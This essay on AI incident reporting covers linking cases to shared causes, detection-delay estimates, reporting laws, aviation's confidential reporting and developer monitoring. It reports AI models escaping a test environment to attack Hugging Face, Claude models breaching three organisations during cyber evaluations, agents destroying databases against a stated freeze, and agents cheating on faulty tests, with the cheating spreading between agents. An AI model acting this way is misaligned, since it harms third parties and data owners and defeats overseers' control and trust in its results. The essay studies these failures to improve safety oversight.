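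The destroyed databases and the gamed tests may share a cause. Rogero reproduces METR results in which a model cheated in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt asked it not to. That closely resembles an agent ignoring a freeze. OpenAI reports that Sol took severely unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, and mentions both destructive cleanups and cheating on tasks. It suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence. Nobody has confirmed this with a controlled experiment, but a search for similar incidents would not find this possible link.

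The clearest example of logs revealing a hidden family of incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rogero, the models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months. OpenAI noticed only when that system crashed in early July. It removed the models' administrator access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to use the same system, and they attacked Hugging Face shortly afterwards. The patches had closed particular routes without changing what the models were trying to do.

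OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records and nine days later published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) notes that the review covered 141,006 runs and that the three incidents involved six of them, about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* adds that two of the organisations had not detected the activity, so a database that relies on reports from victims would probably have missed it.

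A properly isolated test environment would have prevented all of these incidents, but the models may have acted for different reasons. OpenAI's models were apparently trying to get the answers to their test. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, so until then it may have been treating the target as part of the exercise.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose one cause produces 20 events a month, spread evenly across five products. People report 10% of the events, and coders give 80% of those reports the right cause code. The database gains 1.6 linked reports a month (20 × 0.10 × 0.80). If an analyst investigates after the third linked report, the average wait is about 1.9 months (3 / 1.6). An analyst who looks at only one product gets 0.32 linked reports a month and waits 9.4 months on average.

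Five analysts, each watching one product, would do better than that. On average, the first to collect three reports would do so after about 4.1 months, which is still more than twice the wait with pooled reports. By then the cause would have produced about 83 events, compared with 38 under pooling.

| Approach | Linked reports a month | Average wait for three |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 0.32 | 9.4 months |
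| One product, every report coded correctly | 0.40 | 7.5 months |
| One product, 20% of events reported | 0.64 | 4.7 months |
| All five products pooled | 1.6 | 1.9 months |
| Pooled, with 20% of events reported | 3.2 | 0.9 months |

Pooling helps most because it multiplies the number of linked reports by five, while perfect coding multiplies it by only 1.25. Better reporting could help more in the long run, since reporting half of all events would already speed up detection as much as pooling does. But pooling needs no new reports, only shared codes and a way to match records across databases.

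The 80% figure assumes that a suitable code exists. If nobody has yet thought of "stated limit overridden" as a cause, no report can be coded correctly and the wait never ends, however many people report. An analyst therefore also has to read some uncoded incidents to look for new causes.

These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot when the numbers are so small. Even with pooling, there is a 5% chance of waiting more than 3.9 months.

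### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculation assumes that events are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this when agents work together. In its 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents in teams, 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work.

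Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the team's record cheated too. The rejected code gave them a working method. Responses also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they did post warnings, the share was 12% after the same three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

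An incident database could receive dozens of reports from such a network, all apparently showing the same failure. The incidents would share a cause, since preventing the first cheat would have prevented many of the rest, but they would be poor evidence that agents elsewhere are likely to cheat. An analyst should therefore count separate groups of agents rather than individual agents.

Requiring the three reports to come from separate groups of events adds very little delay. Suppose the 20 monthly events come in five groups of four, and each event still has an 8% chance of producing a correctly coded report. The chance that a group produces at least one is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. The analyst would wait an average of 2.1 months for reports from three separate groups, about a week longer than for any three reports.

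Vaid's experiments are limited because he planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit also carried over poorly in some conditions. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% without earlier exposure to a cheat. Spread therefore seems most likely among agents that share a workspace or a conversation, and a database can record whether they did.

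### The minimum record

The failures above suggest eight items that an analyst needs for testing a link.

| Item | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the failures started or stopped with an update |
| Base model | Whether different products run on the same model |
| Instructions given | Whether anyone stated a limit, and whether the agent received it |
| Permissions | Whether tighter access would have blocked the action |
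| Action log | What the agent did and in what order, including any other agents' work it read |
| Whether an adversary was involved | Whether someone planted instructions or attacked the system |
| Candidate causes, with confidence | Which explanations are still possible |
| Repair tried | Whether the failure continued afterwards |

The public records of the two GPT-5.6 deletions include the model and a fairly specific account of each mistake, but not the full instructions or action logs, so an outsider can't check whether the agent had any warning that the database was live. The records of the Replit case include the instruction the agent overrode but not the exact model version.

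Few reporters could fill in all eight items. A user may know the instructions but not the base model, while the developer may have the action log but not know what the user lost. The log is the most urgent item to collect. At 1.6 linked reports a month, the third report arrives an average of 1.25 months after the first, so a company that keeps logs for only 30 days will often have deleted the first one by then. Database operators should therefore request the log after the first report.

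The repair is the easiest item to forget to record. OpenAI's patches in early July failed within days. A dated record of that failure would have been evidence against the theory that weaknesses in one internal system were the whole problem.

### What the reporting laws request

Legislators have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but mostly for severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions.

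| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | Stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only the deception |
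| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as California | 72 hours | Only the deception |

The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered events such as a failure of technical controls, if they showed an increased risk of a disaster with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

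California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and medical devices but not ordinary coding agents. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate EU duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

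None of these laws would have brought together the related cases of destroyed databases. California's definition would normally exclude the loss of a company's records because it is not death or injury. The exploitation of OpenAI's internal system comes closer to qualifying, but the clause would apply only if the models had used deception and had materially increased catastrophic risk, a judgement the developer makes first.

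The required contents of a report matter as much as the threshold for filing one. California's form must cover the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. A company could provide all four without giving the exact model version, the permissions or a cause. The OECD's common reporting framework is broader, with 29 criteria, but only seven are mandatory.

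The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring the minimum record. It asks for the model involved, the chain of events, the company's response and a root cause analysis, including relevant inputs and outputs. It also asks for related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. But signatories have to provide this information only after a serious incident, which is too late for an early warning.

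### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

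The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA cannot penalise pilots, and it removes names before sharing anything with the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events, including ones that harmed nobody. Analysts read the reports and can call the reporter to ask, for example, how a crew had understood an instruction. They then remove identifying details. Kumar and colleagues note that the system also combines several reports of one event into a single incident. If a hazard seems urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it can't order a repair.

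If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions, though it can still record that the violation took place. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI near misses. An independent recipient could accept reports from employees, testers and customers as well as companies. It could ask the company involved for logs before they are deleted, and send other developers a description of the failure without naming its source. If someone had noticed and shared the April case at Anthropic, other developers would have had about three months to check their test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

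The ASRS also has weaknesses that AI would make worse. Its reports can't show how common a problem is, or whether it is increasing, because people choose what to report. Voluntary reporting also depends on someone noticing the problem. Pilots usually do, but two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing.

Mandatory reporting covers companies that would rather not report, and can require them to look for failures. But companies may report as little as the law allows, as some medical device makers did when they sent the FDA incomplete reports. It makes sense to require reports of serious harm and accept voluntary reports of everything else. The two also support each other, because offering immunity for voluntary reports does little to motivate companies that face no penalties.

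Four objections apply to both. One is privacy, because an action log can contain private emails, source code and passwords. Sidhu and colleagues point out that removing names may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining data. The recipient could collect only the passages relevant to the cause and leave the full log with the developer, under an order to preserve it.

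Companies may also want to keep their base model, safeguards or customers secret. Most of this information doesn't need to be public for linking to work. The recipient could give each base model a code number, so analysts can see that two products share a model without learning which one. This fails when only one company fits the description, which will happen often in an industry with so few leading developers.

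Liability is harder to deal with because a regulator can waive its own fines but can't stop a customer from suing over a lost database, and it would be unfair to take away that right. A narrower rule would stop lawyers from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs. Companies would still take some risk by reporting, so the rule would probably bring in more reports of near misses than of serious harms.

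Finally, AI agents could generate far more reports than the ASRS receives, which is around 100,000 a year, because they carry out far more tasks than there are flights and software could file reports automatically. The recipient could ask companies to send counts of routine failures and full records only for new or severe ones. It would still need staff to read those records, because unread reports would also delay detection.

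### What developers can see for themselves

Developers have the best view of their own systems. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a language model to summarise conversations, software to cluster the summaries, and another model to label each cluster. It lets staff see what people use the product for and spot coordinated misuse without reading individual conversations. To look for causes of failures, a developer would instead need to cluster summaries of how the model behaved.

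OpenAI looks for misbehaviour more directly. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff and had both Sol and the previous model continue them. A monitoring model classified each continuation, including the written reasoning, by type of misalignment and by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than the previous model.

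Since both models received the same beginnings, different tasks can't explain the result. OpenAI also knows how many sessions it tested, so it has the denominator that public databases lack. The simulation is imperfect, since a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the model differently from the public.

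Outsiders can read the company's conclusions and three short summaries of misbehaviour, but they can't read the sessions, apply a different cause code or check whether another developer's model does the same thing. Even the developer misses harms that show up only later or elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

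In the invented example, a developer that monitored every session of one product and coded 80% of the events correctly would find three linked events in about 0.9 months, twice as fast as an outsider who pooled public reports on all five products. If all five developers monitored their products this way and shared what they found, they would find three in less than six days. But monitoring works only if someone is looking for the right thing. Anthropic already had the transcripts of its April runs, but found the break-ins only after OpenAI had described its own.
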